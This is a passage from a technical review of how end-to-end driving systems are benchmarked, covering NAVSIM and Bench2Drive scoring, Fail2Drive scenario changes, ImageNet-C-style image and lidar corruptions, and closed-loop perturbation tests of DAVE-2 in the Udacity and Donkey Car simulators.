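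The recorded traffic can't respond to the tested car. If the car brakes where the human driver did not, the vehicle behind may drive into it. NAVSIM therefore doesn't penalize some collisions, such as those that happen while the tested car is standing still. The system also never has to correct its own earlier mistakes, because it plans only once.

Version 2 addresses part of this. After scoring the first plan, it presents follow-up scenes that begin from slightly different positions and angles. According to *RAP* (2025), these use 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that reconstructs a scene from recorded images and renders it from new viewpoints. The scenes exist before the test begins, so no one has to render images while a system is being tested. The combined score is

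$$S = S_1 \sum_j w_j\,S_{2,j},$$

where $S_1$ is the score for the first plan, $S_{2,j}$ the score in follow-up scene $j$, and $w_j$ a weight that is larger the closer that scene starts to where the first plan ended. If the first plan scores 0.9 and two follow-up scenes score 0.8 and 0.4 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the result is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

The score for each scene also has new multipliers for driving the wrong way and ignoring a traffic light, and its weighted average now includes lane keeping and consistency between successive plans. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes a filter that cancels a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. For example, a car that crosses the centre line to pass an obstacle is not penalised if the human did the same.

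*Latent-WAM++* (2026) describes its version 2 evaluation as reactive, but the system still submits one plan per scene and never revises it. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues therefore don't count either version as fully closed-loop.

### Top scores in late 2026

The best systems on Bench2Drive now have driving scores close to the maximum. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran eight systems on all 220 routes and reported the results in October 2026. TFv6, a recent version of the TransFuser family, had a driving score of 94.47 and a success rate of 86%. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that reads the positions of other road users directly from the simulator, had 96.59 and 91%. The best driving score in Jia and colleagues' original tests was 42.91. The public Bench2Drive ranking lags behind these results, and its top entry in June 2026 was AlignDrive, with 89.07.

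Despite its driving score of 94, TFv6 failed to complete about 31 of the 220 routes cleanly, and each route is only about 150 metres long.

On the first version of NAVSIM, *Driving on Registers* (January 2026) reported 94.6 out of 100 for its camera-based system DrivoR, up from RAP's 93.8 in October 2025. The recorded human drivers score 94.8, according to *TerraTransfer++* (2026). On version 2, *Adaptive-WAM* (August 2026) reported 89.9 using only a front camera.

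A system could nearly match the human score while driving less safely than a human, because it could make up for crashes by driving faster. The human drivers get full marks for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and lose points almost entirely on progress, where they average 87.5. A plan with 95% progress and full marks otherwise scores 97.9. A system that produced such plans but caused a collision or left the road in 3 of every 100 scenes would average 95.0 and rank above the human drivers.

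The CARLA Leaderboard's organisers advise against comparing scores from before and after the formula changed. The 2024 scores below 10 therefore can't serve as a baseline for newer ones.

### Adding noise to the camera image

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested five systems on a standard subset of ten Bench2Drive routes, with random noise added to the images at the highest of five severity levels.

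| System | Driving score, clean | Driving score, noisy | Routes with a collision, clean | Routes with a collision, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 2 | 4 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 2 | 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 3 | 7 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 5 | 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 6 | 7 |

SparseDriveV2 fell from second place on clean images to fourth on noisy ones, so a ranking on clean images is a poor guide to performance on noisy ones, but ten routes are too few to interpret small differences. Fang and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts each network while it drives. It raised TCP-traj's score on noisy images to 56.0, higher than the system had scored on clean ones, and raised the other four systems' noisy scores by 5 to 9 points. These gains may be overstated, because the team reported the best configuration where it had more than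 one.

On NAVSIM's first version, the same noise lowered seven systems' scores by 1.0 to 13.5 points. DriveVLA-W0 had the lowest score on clean images, 87.1, but lost only one point and finished second on noisy ones. The drops are mostly smaller than on Bench2Drive, but a NAVSIM plan covers only four seconds, while errors on Bench2Drive can build up over a whole route. The smaller drops therefore don't mean that the NAVSIM systems are more robust.

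Bench2Drive includes rain and fog, which are different from this kind of noise, but each of a scenario's five routes has its own weather and town. If a system fails on the foggy route, the cause could be the fog, the town or the particular stretch of road.

### Changing the scenario

The clearest evidence on how driving systems handle unfamiliar situations comes from *Fail2Drive* (2026), for which Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other a modified version, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. The researchers ran each system three times.

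| System | Driving score reported on Bench2Drive | Driving score, standard scenarios | Success rate, standard scenarios | Success rate, modified scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 74.1 | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 82.6 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 83.3 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Orion | 77.8 | 53.0 | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| TCP | 59.9 | 24.7 | 39.1% | 31.4% |
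| UniAD | 45.8 | 47.5 | 36.3% | 27.6% |

Gerstenecker and colleagues report that success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to each system's starting level, which amounts to about 15 percentage points. The figures for TCP look wrong because its driving score is listed below its success rate, which is impossible when every successful route scores 100. If the two columns are swapped for TCP, the average relative drop is about 20%.

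The size of the drop depended heavily on what changed. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that, for the four strongest systems, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate fell by 7% when the systems had to brake for something that looked unfamiliar, by 34% when they had to steer around it, and by 54% when they needed new behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

None of the four systems stopped reliably for a wall across the road, and their scores fell from about 100 to zero. Most of the walls carried a printed picture of a road, which could fool a camera, but TransFuser++ also has lidar and still hit them. PlanT 2.0 doesn't need to recognise anything, because the simulator gives it the position of every object, but its score also fell from 100 to zero at roadworks when the cones were missing and only the large warning sign remained. It had apparently learned to change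 lanes for cones, but not for blocked lanes in general.

The team extended a rule-based driver to handle the new scenarios, and it succeeded on 95% of the modified routes. This confirms that the routes are drivable, but it doesn't measure how well rules generalise, since the team wrote the rules with these scenarios in mind.

### Moving to another town

Fang and colleagues trained the driving system SparseDrive only on recordings from Boston, then tested it offline on recordings from three districts of Singapore. The recordings came from nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. The average distance between the planned and the recorded path rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to 1.06–1.32 metres in Singapore, and the share of plans that led to a collision rose from 0.01% to 0.10–0.51%. Traffic in Singapore drives on the left, so the traffic rules changed along with the scenery.

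### Have the systems learned to drive or learned the benchmark?

Bench2Drive's training data covers the same 44 scenarios and towns as its test routes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* therefore calls it a "training" benchmark, and Gerstenecker and colleagues object that a high score may come from memorising CARLA's scenarios.

A table in Fail2Drive supports the objection for some systems. The benchmark's standard scenarios are ordinary CARLA scenarios on new routes, but Orion's driving score on them is 25 points lower than on Bench2Drive, and HiP-AD's is 13 points lower. The new routes don't seem to be much harder, because TransFuser++ and SimLingo lost less than three points. However, these two systems succeeded about a quarter less often when the scenarios changed.

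Most of these systems learn by imitating an expert, a driving program with full information about the simulated world, and the choice of expert also affects their scores. Bench2Drive's official data comes from Think2Drive, but *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) used PDM-Lite and attributes part of its high score to PDM-Lite's better driving. A gap between two entries may therefore reflect the experts they imitated more than their own designs.

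Jia and colleagues had anticipated this problem. Teams used to collect their own training data, which made it impossible to tell a better algorithm from a better dataset. The two million official frames were meant to make the comparison fair, and they do when teams use them, but not when teams bring data from another expert. Sharing the training data also doesn't address the charge of memorisation, because it doesn't make the test any less familiar.

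Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes ignores a system's steering and heads for the next point on the route. When they switched this off on the ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD, another system, stayed at about 52. A dummy driver that ignored its sensors, held a constant 18 km/h and steered towards the route points scored 48.6, so a score near 50 on those routes is little evidence that a system can perceive its surroundings.

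Besides changing the formula, the CARLA Leaderboard's organisers have responded to gaming more directly by running each submission on their own servers, limiting teams to 20 submissions a month and banning any team that uses the simulator's hidden information.

Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid training on Fail2Drive's routes, scenarios and objects, but these are all public and teams report their own results, so the rule depends on the teams' honesty. The researchers claim that a system that fails in CARLA is not ready for real roads, but they don't claim that success in the simulator carries over to real driving.

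## Image perturbations applied to recorded driving data

The noise that lowered SparseDriveV2's score on Bench2Drive was one perturbation at one strength. Researchers apply many kinds of perturbation at several strengths, usually to stored images, to find out which changes a system can handle. Using stored images saves simulation time and makes comparisons fair, since every network receives the same images and the correct answers already exist.

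### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

Most of these benchmarks follow ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers (networks that name the main object in a photograph). Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 altered versions of the image set.

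The corruptions in ImageNet-C are the same for every network and imitate ordinary problems, such as camera noise in poor light. An adversarial attack searches for the small change that most harms one particular network's predictions. A good score therefore means that a classifier handles common problems well on average, but an attacker may still be able to fool it.

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that a network gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its *corruption error* is

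$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

A network can get a low mean corruption error (mCE) just by being more accurate on clean images. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong, and ResNet-50, a later network, 23.9%. Suppose a corruption raises these figures to 80% and 60.4%, averaged over the five levels. ResNet-50's corruption error is its error rate divided by AlexNet's, 60.4/80 or 75.5%, although both networks lost 36.5 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error first and would be 100% in this example. In the actual tests, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%, meaning that it made fewer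 mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images but its accuracy fell slightly more.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because a network trained on them will seem more robust than it is. They supply four others, including speckle noise and spatter, for developers to check their progress before the final test.

A companion set, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which the picture changes slightly from frame to frame. It measures how often a classifier's answer changes between neighbouring frames. For ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, the answer changed 15.6% of the time when the image gradually grew or shrank. Such instability matters for driving because the camera delivers a continuous stream of similar images, and abrupt changes in the output could cause jerky steering.

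### Detecting objects in degraded street scenes

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions at the same five levels to test object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name the object. One of their three datasets, Cityscapes-C, contains street scenes. They scored detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places the boxes accurately and raises few false alarms.

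Their main measure is the mean performance under corruption,

$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s},$$

where $P_{c,s}$ is the detector's score under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Dividing this by the score on clean images gives the relative performance, rPC. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, scored 36.4 on clean street scenes and 12.2 on corrupted ones, so it kept only a third of its performance. It kept 60% on PASCAL VOC, a set of simpler everyday photographs. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

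The relative score has the same weakness as ImageNet-C's mCE: a detector that is more accurate on clean images can look more robust even when the corruptions cost it just as many points. On COCO, a third collection of photographs, three detectors lost almost the same amount:

| Detector | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
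| Faster R-CNN, larger ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

Hybrid Task Cascade is clearly the best choice for corrupted images, but this is because it is more accurate on clean images to begin with. Michaelis and colleagues ask entrants to submit the clean score along with mPC and rPC, so readers can distinguish robustness to corruption from accuracy on clean images.

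They also report that detectors that score better on the artificial corruptions are more robust to natural ones. Without this link, the benchmark would be of little use for predicting how detectors perform in bad weather. Their test material includes real rain, snow and night scenes from BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, but the fog, from Foggy Cityscapes, is computer-generated.

These detectors are old, but recent driving systems are still sensitive to noise, as Fang and colleagues' tests on Bench2Drive and NAVSIM showed.

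### Corrupting lidar data

A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, so it needs its own perturbations. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) uses 31 lidar perturbations, most of them from two collections, 3D-Corruptions-AD and MultiCorrupt. Some imitate snow, rain, fog or strong sunlight. Others remove whole laser beams, thin out the points, add noise to their positions or shift the entire cloud as if the sensor were misaligned.

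The detailed weather models calculate how light scatters, which took too long for use on a moving car. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore added a simpler version in which a point at distance $d$ survives with probability

$$P_{\text{surv}}(d) = e^{-\alpha d},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means worse weather. With $\alpha$ at 0.02 per metre, 82% of the points at 10 metres survive, 37% at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. The program also adds false points close to the sensor, like the reflections from nearby droplets.

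### A catalogue of 38 image perturbations

By 2025 the literature on image perturbations was large and scattered. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched the research-paper databases Scopus and arXiv for work on image perturbations, neural networks and driver assistance, and got 2,943 results. They ranked these by citations and date, then read from the top until ten papers in a row added nothing new. This left 20 sources and 38 perturbations, which they sorted into eight groups.

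| Group | Perturbations | Dropped before testing |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, Poisson, impulse, speckle, JPEG artefacts | None |
| Blur and focus | Defocus, motion, zoom and Gaussian blur, low-pass filter | Zoom blur |
| Weather | Frosted glass, snow, fog, brightness, contrast | None |
| Distortion | Elastic, pixelation, sample pairing, sharpening | None |
| Affine transformations | Shear, scale, translation, rotation, reflection | Shear, rotation, reflection |
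| Graphic patterns | Splatter, dotted lines, zigzags, Canny edges, cutout | None |
| Colour and tone | False colour, phase scrambling, histogram equalisation, white balance, greyscale, saturation, posterisation | None |
| Generative | CycleGAN, style transfer | Both |

The stopping rule favours perturbations that well-cited papers use, whether or not they matter on the road. The list includes dotted lines and zigzags but not rain or sun glare. The team's 2026 study added both, along with smoke and raindrops on the lens.

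### Five perturbations defined

Different programs can use the same perturbation name for different operations, so results are hard to interpret without the formulas. The formulas below come from YAMLE, a Python library with code adapted from ImageNet-C. They treat a pixel's value $x$ as a number from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and any result outside that range becomes 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

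**Gaussian noise** adds a separate random number to every colour value of every pixel:

$$x' = x + n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

At the highest level, $\sigma$ is 0.38, and about a fifth of the values in a mid-grey area end up at pure black or full brightness.

**Motion blur** replaces each pixel by a weighted average of the pixels along a short line through it, at a randomly chosen angle:

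$$x'(p) = \sum_{k=-r}^{r} w_k\, x(p + k u), \qquad w_k \propto e^{-k^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

Here $p$ is the pixel's position, $u$ is the direction of the line, and $r$ is how far the line reaches on either side. The weights add up to 1, so smearing the image does not darken it.

**Fog** adds a random cloud pattern $F$, with values between 0 and 1, and then scales the result back:

$$x' = (x + aF)\,\frac{m}{m + a},$$

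where $m$ is the brightest value in the original image. If $m$ is 1 and $a$ is 3, the differences between objects shrink to a quarter of their original size. Even the mildest level, with $a$ at 1.5, shrinks them to 40%. The formula ignores distance, so it veils a car 10 metres ahead as much as one 100 metres ahead, which real fog does not do. Foggy Cityscapes sets its fog by how much light is lost per metre, as the lidar formula does.

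**Contrast** moves every value towards or away from the image's average, $\mu$:

$$x' = \mu + k(x - \mu).$$

Suppose a lane marking has a value of 0.8, the road has a value of 0.4, and the whole image averages 0.45. At the highest level, $k$ is 0.05, and the difference between marking and road shrinks from 0.4 to 0.02, which is almost invisible. If $k$ were 2, the difference would grow to 0.65 and the marking would stand out more.

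**Cutout** hides part of the image behind one or more black rectangles. It isn't one of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.utils.perturbation* shows a typical procedure, which picks a random position for one corner of each rectangle and then multiplies every pixel inside it by zero. The size and number of the rectangles determine the strength.

| Setting in YAMLE (larger images) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
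|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Motion blur, $r$ and $\sigma$ | 10, 3 | 15, 5 | 15, 8 | 15, 12 | 20, 15 |
| Fog, $a$ | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Contrast, $k$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Levels 3 and 4 of fog have the same strength but differ in the texture of the cloud pattern.

The names of perturbations can be misleading. For example, all five of YAMLE's contrast levels lower the contrast, whereas Lambertenghi and colleagues describe their contrast perturbation as raising it, so a network that does well under one may do badly under the other. According to Seldon's documentation, a lower factor gives more contrast, but under Seldon's formula it gives less.

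### Which perturbations make a fair test

A perturbation is a fair test only if the correct answer for the original image is still correct for the altered one. Lambertenghi and colleagues inspected the 38 perturbations by hand and dropped five for failing this condition. A large rotation can turn the road upside down. Shearing slants the picture and pushes parts of it out of the frame, and their version of reflection attaches a mirrored copy of the scene to the original. Even a person might not know how to steer from these images.

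They dropped the generative method CycleGAN, which translates images from one visual style to another, because it works only on images like those it was trained on. They also dropped the other generative method, style transfer, which repaints a scene in the manner of a painting, because it often adds exaggerated textures and colours. Although stylised images make poor tests, they can be good training material. Michaelis and colleagues found that adding them to the training set made detectors considerably more robust.

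Zoom blur met the validity criterion but was too slow. The team wanted to use the same perturbations in a simulator running at 30 images per second, which allows 33.3 milliseconds per image, and zoom blur took 95.6 milliseconds. Excluding it left 32 perturbations.

An altered image can also be a fair test if the tester changes the expected output to match. For example, a tester can mirror a road image from left to right if they also reverse the sign of the steering command. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained their steering network on such pairs in their 2026 study.

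### Setting the maximum strength by eye

The strength of each perturbation also needs a limit, since any network fails on a completely black image. Lambertenghi and colleagues increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the strength just below that point as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026), which describes the team's software, adds that three assessors did this independently and then agreed on the limit, judging whether a person could still confidently decide how to drive.

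This is a sensible way to exclude impossible images, because if a person can still drive by an image, the network should be able to as well. However, three people are a small panel, and the method doesn't make levels comparable across perturbations. Level 3 fog and level 3 JPEG artefacts are alike only in being in the middle of their own ranges. The levels also don't match those of ImageNet-C, which has its own settings.

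An alternative is to measure how much each perturbation changes the images. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the sets of features that a trained image network extracts from the original and altered images. They plotted a steering network's accuracy against this distance and placed more perturbation levels where accuracy changed quickly. For recordings from real cars, they found steering least sensitive to blur and noise and most sensitive to changes in brightness. Unlike judgement by eye, FID puts blur and brightness on one scale, though that scale depends on the features one particular network extracts.

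### How SegFormer coped

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested 30 of their perturbations on SegFormer, a transformer that performs *semantic segmentation*, labelling every pixel of an image as road, vehicle, traffic light and so on. They left out scaling and translation because these move objects away from their labelled positions.

The images came from Virtual KITTI, which recreates five real driving scenes in a game engine. They are rendered rather than filmed, but they count as recorded data in the sense that the network cannot influence them. Rendering supplies an exact label for every pixel and lets researchers replay the same scene in different weather. The team trained SegFormer on three scenes in clear weather and tested it on a fourth.

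The score is *intersection over union* (IoU). For each class of object,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|},$$

where $P$ is the set of pixels that the network assigns to the class and $T$ the set that truly belongs to it. Suppose a car covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900 as car, 700 of them correctly. The two sets together cover 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 700/1,200, or 0.58. The final score is the average over all classes, which gives a small class such as traffic lights as much weight as the road.

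SegFormer scored 0.66 on unaltered images. The table shows selected results, with the average over the five levels and the scores at the least and most harmful levels.

| Perturbation | Average IoU | Least harmful level | Most harmful level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Sample pairing | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| False colour | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
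| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Motion blur | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cutout | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Impulse noise, which scatters very bright and very dark pixels over the image, and sample pairing, which blends two regions of the image together, did the most damage. At the strongest level, each reduced SegFormer's score by about 70%. Averaging across strength levels hides large differences between them. Phase scrambling, which uses a Fourier transform to disturb the image's colour channels, had no effect at its mildest, but at its strongest it was almost as harmful as impulse noise.

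Nineteen of the 30 perturbations, including all five graphic patterns and most of the colour changes, lowered the average by no more than 0.04. SegFormer's fall from 0.66 to 0.65 under splatter is evidence that it copes well with that perturbation. Lambertenghi and colleagues' conclusion that every category of perturbation exposes robustness problems is therefore hard to defend for this network.

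The sample pairing result may also overstate SegFormer's weakness. Blending one part of a street scene into another can put a faint image of a car on an empty stretch of road that is still labelled "road". If the network detects a car there, this counts as an error, although a person might see one too.

Changes in brightness barely affected SegFormer, but noise affected it badly. Shen and colleagues found the reverse for steering. The two experiments used different images and set perturbation levels differently, so they don't establish that segmentation and steering have opposite weaknesses. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a ranking of perturbations for one task holds for another.

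### Training on perturbed images

Perturbed images can also be used for training. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied the perturbations at full strength to a fifth scene in clear weather and trained SegFormer on the perturbed images for one more pass. They then tested it on the original test scene in Virtual KITTI's six kinds of weather.

| Weather in the test scene | IoU before | IoU after |
|---|---|---|
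| Clear | 0.663 | 0.718 |
| Morning | 0.667 | 0.709 |
| Overcast | 0.669 | 0.707 |
| Sunset | 0.685 | 0.748 |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 |

The paper's text gives 0.78 for clear weather after training, but its table of results has 0.718, which is closer to the other gains.

The improvement in rain is the most persuasive because none of the 38 perturbations imitates rain, so SegFormer must have learned something more general than how to undo a particular filter. Earlier studies reviewed by Michaelis and colleagues found that training on a single corruption does not help with others, so the variety of the perturbations was probably important. The gain in fog is weaker evidence of general learning because a fog filter was among the training perturbations, and the score in fog remained well below the score in clear weather.

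Some of the gain is unrelated to the perturbations. The retrained network had also seen an extra scene, and its score rose by 0.04 to 0.06 in the four easier kinds of weather. The experiment didn't include a second copy retrained on the same scene without perturbations, so the extra scene's contribution is unknown. The gains of 0.155 in fog and 0.265 in rain are large enough that the perturbations very likely account for most of them.

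### What recorded images leave out

An image filter changes only how a recorded scene looks. When Lambertenghi and colleagues add artificial snow to a sunny scene, the road is still dry, the other drivers keep their usual speed and no one has switched on their headlights. The result measures how well a network performs when snowflakes obscure the image, which is only one of the difficulties of driving in winter.

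Most of these benchmarks also treat each image separately. Random noise differs from one frame to the next, so a system that combines several frames can partly average it out, but a raindrop on the lens blocks the same part of the view for some time. Leonhard and colleagues have added moving effects to their software for this reason. In one version, droplets stick to a virtual lens and slide down over successive frames. In another, the program places droplets over the parts of the image that the network relies on most, which brings the test closer to an adversarial attack.

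An IoU score also doesn't measure how dangerous an error would be on the road. Mislabelling a strip of pixels at the edge of a distant building is harmless, but the same number of pixels could make up a pedestrian. SegFormer issues no driving commands, so the experiment can't connect its errors to a crash or lane departure. Even for a steering network, recorded images can't show whether the car would recover from an error or drift further off course.

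Offline scores only loosely predict driving performance. In tests on a full-size car, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) found that camera perturbations with little effect on offline scores could still cause unstable steering and failures. The 2025 experiments suggest something similar, though they involve two different networks. Snow lowered SegFormer's average score only from 0.66 to 0.64, but DAVE-2 finished just 30% of its drives in the Udacity simulator when the team added snow to its camera images.

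## Image perturbations while the car drives in a simulator

In closed-loop tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that DAVE-2 had trouble with snow. They ran the tests with their open-source library, PerturbationDrive, which alters each camera image from the simulator and passes only the altered version to DAVE-2. DAVE-2's commands then move the simulated car.

As with recorded images, filtered snow doesn't make the road slippery, so these tests measure only how the network reacts to the image.

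### Why each image has to be ready in 33 milliseconds

The time limit that ruled out zoom blur matters because the car keeps following its previous command until the altered image is ready. At 36 km/h, a car travels a third of a metre in 33 milliseconds and almost a metre in the 96 milliseconds that zoom blur needs. A lane departure under zoom blur could therefore result from late steering rather than from the blurred image.

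Lambertenghi and colleagues timed each perturbation 250 times on an Apple M1 processor, using images the same size as the simulators'. Most took less than 10 milliseconds. The researchers applied Donkey Car's time limit to both simulators, although Udacity's lower frame rate would have allowed 50 milliseconds. They assumed that the driving network's computing time was negligible.

### Moving and targeted perturbations

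The 2025 experiments used static perturbations, which alter each image independently of the previous one. In 2026, Leonhard and colleagues added two more kinds.

Dynamic perturbations continue from one image to the next. Some use green-screen video clips of rain, snow, smoke, birds or glare, which the software lays over the camera image after making the green background transparent. Another shows droplets sliding down a virtual lens, and a variant uses snowflakes.

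The five severity levels of the dynamic perturbations range from 20% to 100% opacity. Assessors limited the severity of the static perturbations but did not check the dynamic ones. A dense smoke clip at full opacity might hide the road completely, so the top levels need a similar check before a failure at those levels counts against the driving system.

Attention-guided perturbations alter only the parts of the image that the network relies on most. A method called Grad-CAM estimates how much each region influences the network's output, and the software turns the result into a mask $M$, with values near 1 in the chosen regions and 0 elsewhere. The new image is

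$$x' = M \cdot P(x) + (1 - M) \cdot x,$$

where $x$ is the original image and $P(x)$ is the fully perturbed one. The software can also perturb the same number of randomly chosen pixels for comparison. If noise on the most influential tenth of the image makes the car leave its lane and noise on a random tenth doesn't, the location of the noise matters and not just the amount. Leonhard and colleagues describe these methods but don't report how well any driving system copes with them.

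### DAVE-2 on ten roads

For the 2025 experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues designed ten roads, from straight to winding. They trained one DAVE-2 network in Udacity and another in Donkey Car, and each completed all ten roads with unaltered images. The team then ran every perturbation on every road at all five severity levels, for 50 drives per perturbation in each simulator. A drive succeeded if the car stayed in its lane and reached the end within the time limit.

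| Perturbation | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Translation | 20% | 64% |
| False colour | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Phase scrambling | 56% | 46% |
| Saturation increase | 68% | 46% |
| Scaling | 70% | 46% |
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 98% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Impulse noise | 96% | 100% |
| Zigzags | 100% | 100% |

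Impulse noise had been one of the two most harmful perturbations for SegFormer, but it hardly affected DAVE-2. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that all the perturbations expose failures, but zigzags caused none in either simulator.

The average success rates hide sharp drops between perturbation levels. The published table lists standard deviations of up to 258 for these rates, which is impossible for percentages. The numbers fit if they are ten times the variance in how many roads the car completed at each level. If so, DAVE-2 completed 10, 10, 6, 1 and 0 of the ten roads under fog in Udacity, presumably from the mildest level to the strongest. Under false colour it completed 9, 3, 0, 0 and 0. The 54% average for fog therefore includes two levels at which the car completed every road and two at which it almost always failed.

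Success rates also don't show whether the car drove worse on the drives it completed. Lambertenghi and colleagues measure *jitter* as the rate at which the cross-track error changes, divided by the lane width, so it describes the car's sideways movement, not the steering command. On successful drives in Udacity, jitter rose from 2.8% with unaltered images to 44.8% with Gaussian noise, although the car still completed 86% of its drives. Even the zigzags raised it to 17.4%.

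Some perturbations also affected the throttle. Poisson noise caused no failures in Udacity, but it cut the average driving time from 97 to 50 seconds, so the car drove almost twice as fast on the same roads. Other driving times in the table are less reliable. For example, the table gives an average of 324 seconds for successful drives under translation, but the time limit was 200 seconds.

### Different simulators or different networks

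DAVE-2 completed 74% of its drives in Udacity and 85% in Donkey Car, averaged over all the perturbations. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that vehicle dynamics likely explain the difference. Udacity moves the car by simulating friction between the wheels and the road, while Donkey Car calculates the new position directly from the commands and the current movement.

Some perturbations did more harm in Donkey Car than in Udacity. Raising the contrast cut success to 52% in Donkey Car but only to 90% in Udacity. Scaling and increased saturation each lowered success by over 20 percentage points more in Donkey Car. Dynamics could make one simulator harder to drive in than the other, but a general difference of this kind would not explain why these particular perturbations did more harm in Donkey Car.

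Alternatively, the two networks may have learned to rely on different features of the image. Each had trained on its own simulator's scenery, and the team acknowledges that this could have affected the results. The false colour perturbation swaps, inverts or averages the colour channels, so it should do the most harm to a network that finds the road by its colour, and might do much less to one that relies on the edges of the lane.

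The failures under increased saturation fit this explanation. In Donkey Car, all 27 failures were timeouts, and the successful drives had little jitter, so the network was apparently still steering well but using too little throttle. In Udacity, 11 of the 16 failures were lane departures. Differences in dynamics could also contribute, for example if one simulated car needs more throttle to keep moving.

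The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the simulator and the network changed together. Comparing each network's commands on stored images before and after a perturbation could separate them, since vehicle dynamics play no part in an offline test. If false colour disturbed the Udacity network's steering much more in this test too, the network would be at least partly responsible. Training several networks in each simulator would also show how much the results vary when the dynamics stay the same.

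The disagreement also affects PerturbationDrive's automatic search for failures. The software can raise the severity of each perturbation until the car fails, or it can use a version of NSGA-II to vary the road, the perturbation and the severity together. The second method needs the perturbations ranked by harmfulness, so that a small step in the search leads to a similar perturbation. Leonhard and colleagues derived a single ranking from tests of DAVE-2 in Udacity and Donkey Car. But snow was among the most harmful perturbations in Udacity and among the least harmful in Donkey Car, so a shared ranking may misdirect the search in both. By default, a search can take up to 7,500 simulations of 30 seconds each, or more than 60 hours of simulated driving.

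### Retraining on the network's own mistakes

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested whether perturbed images could prepare DAVE-2 for the weather effects built into Udacity. They first trained a new network on driving data from a rule-based controller that has access to the route. The controller steers by following points along the road and slows down when the car strays from the lane centre.

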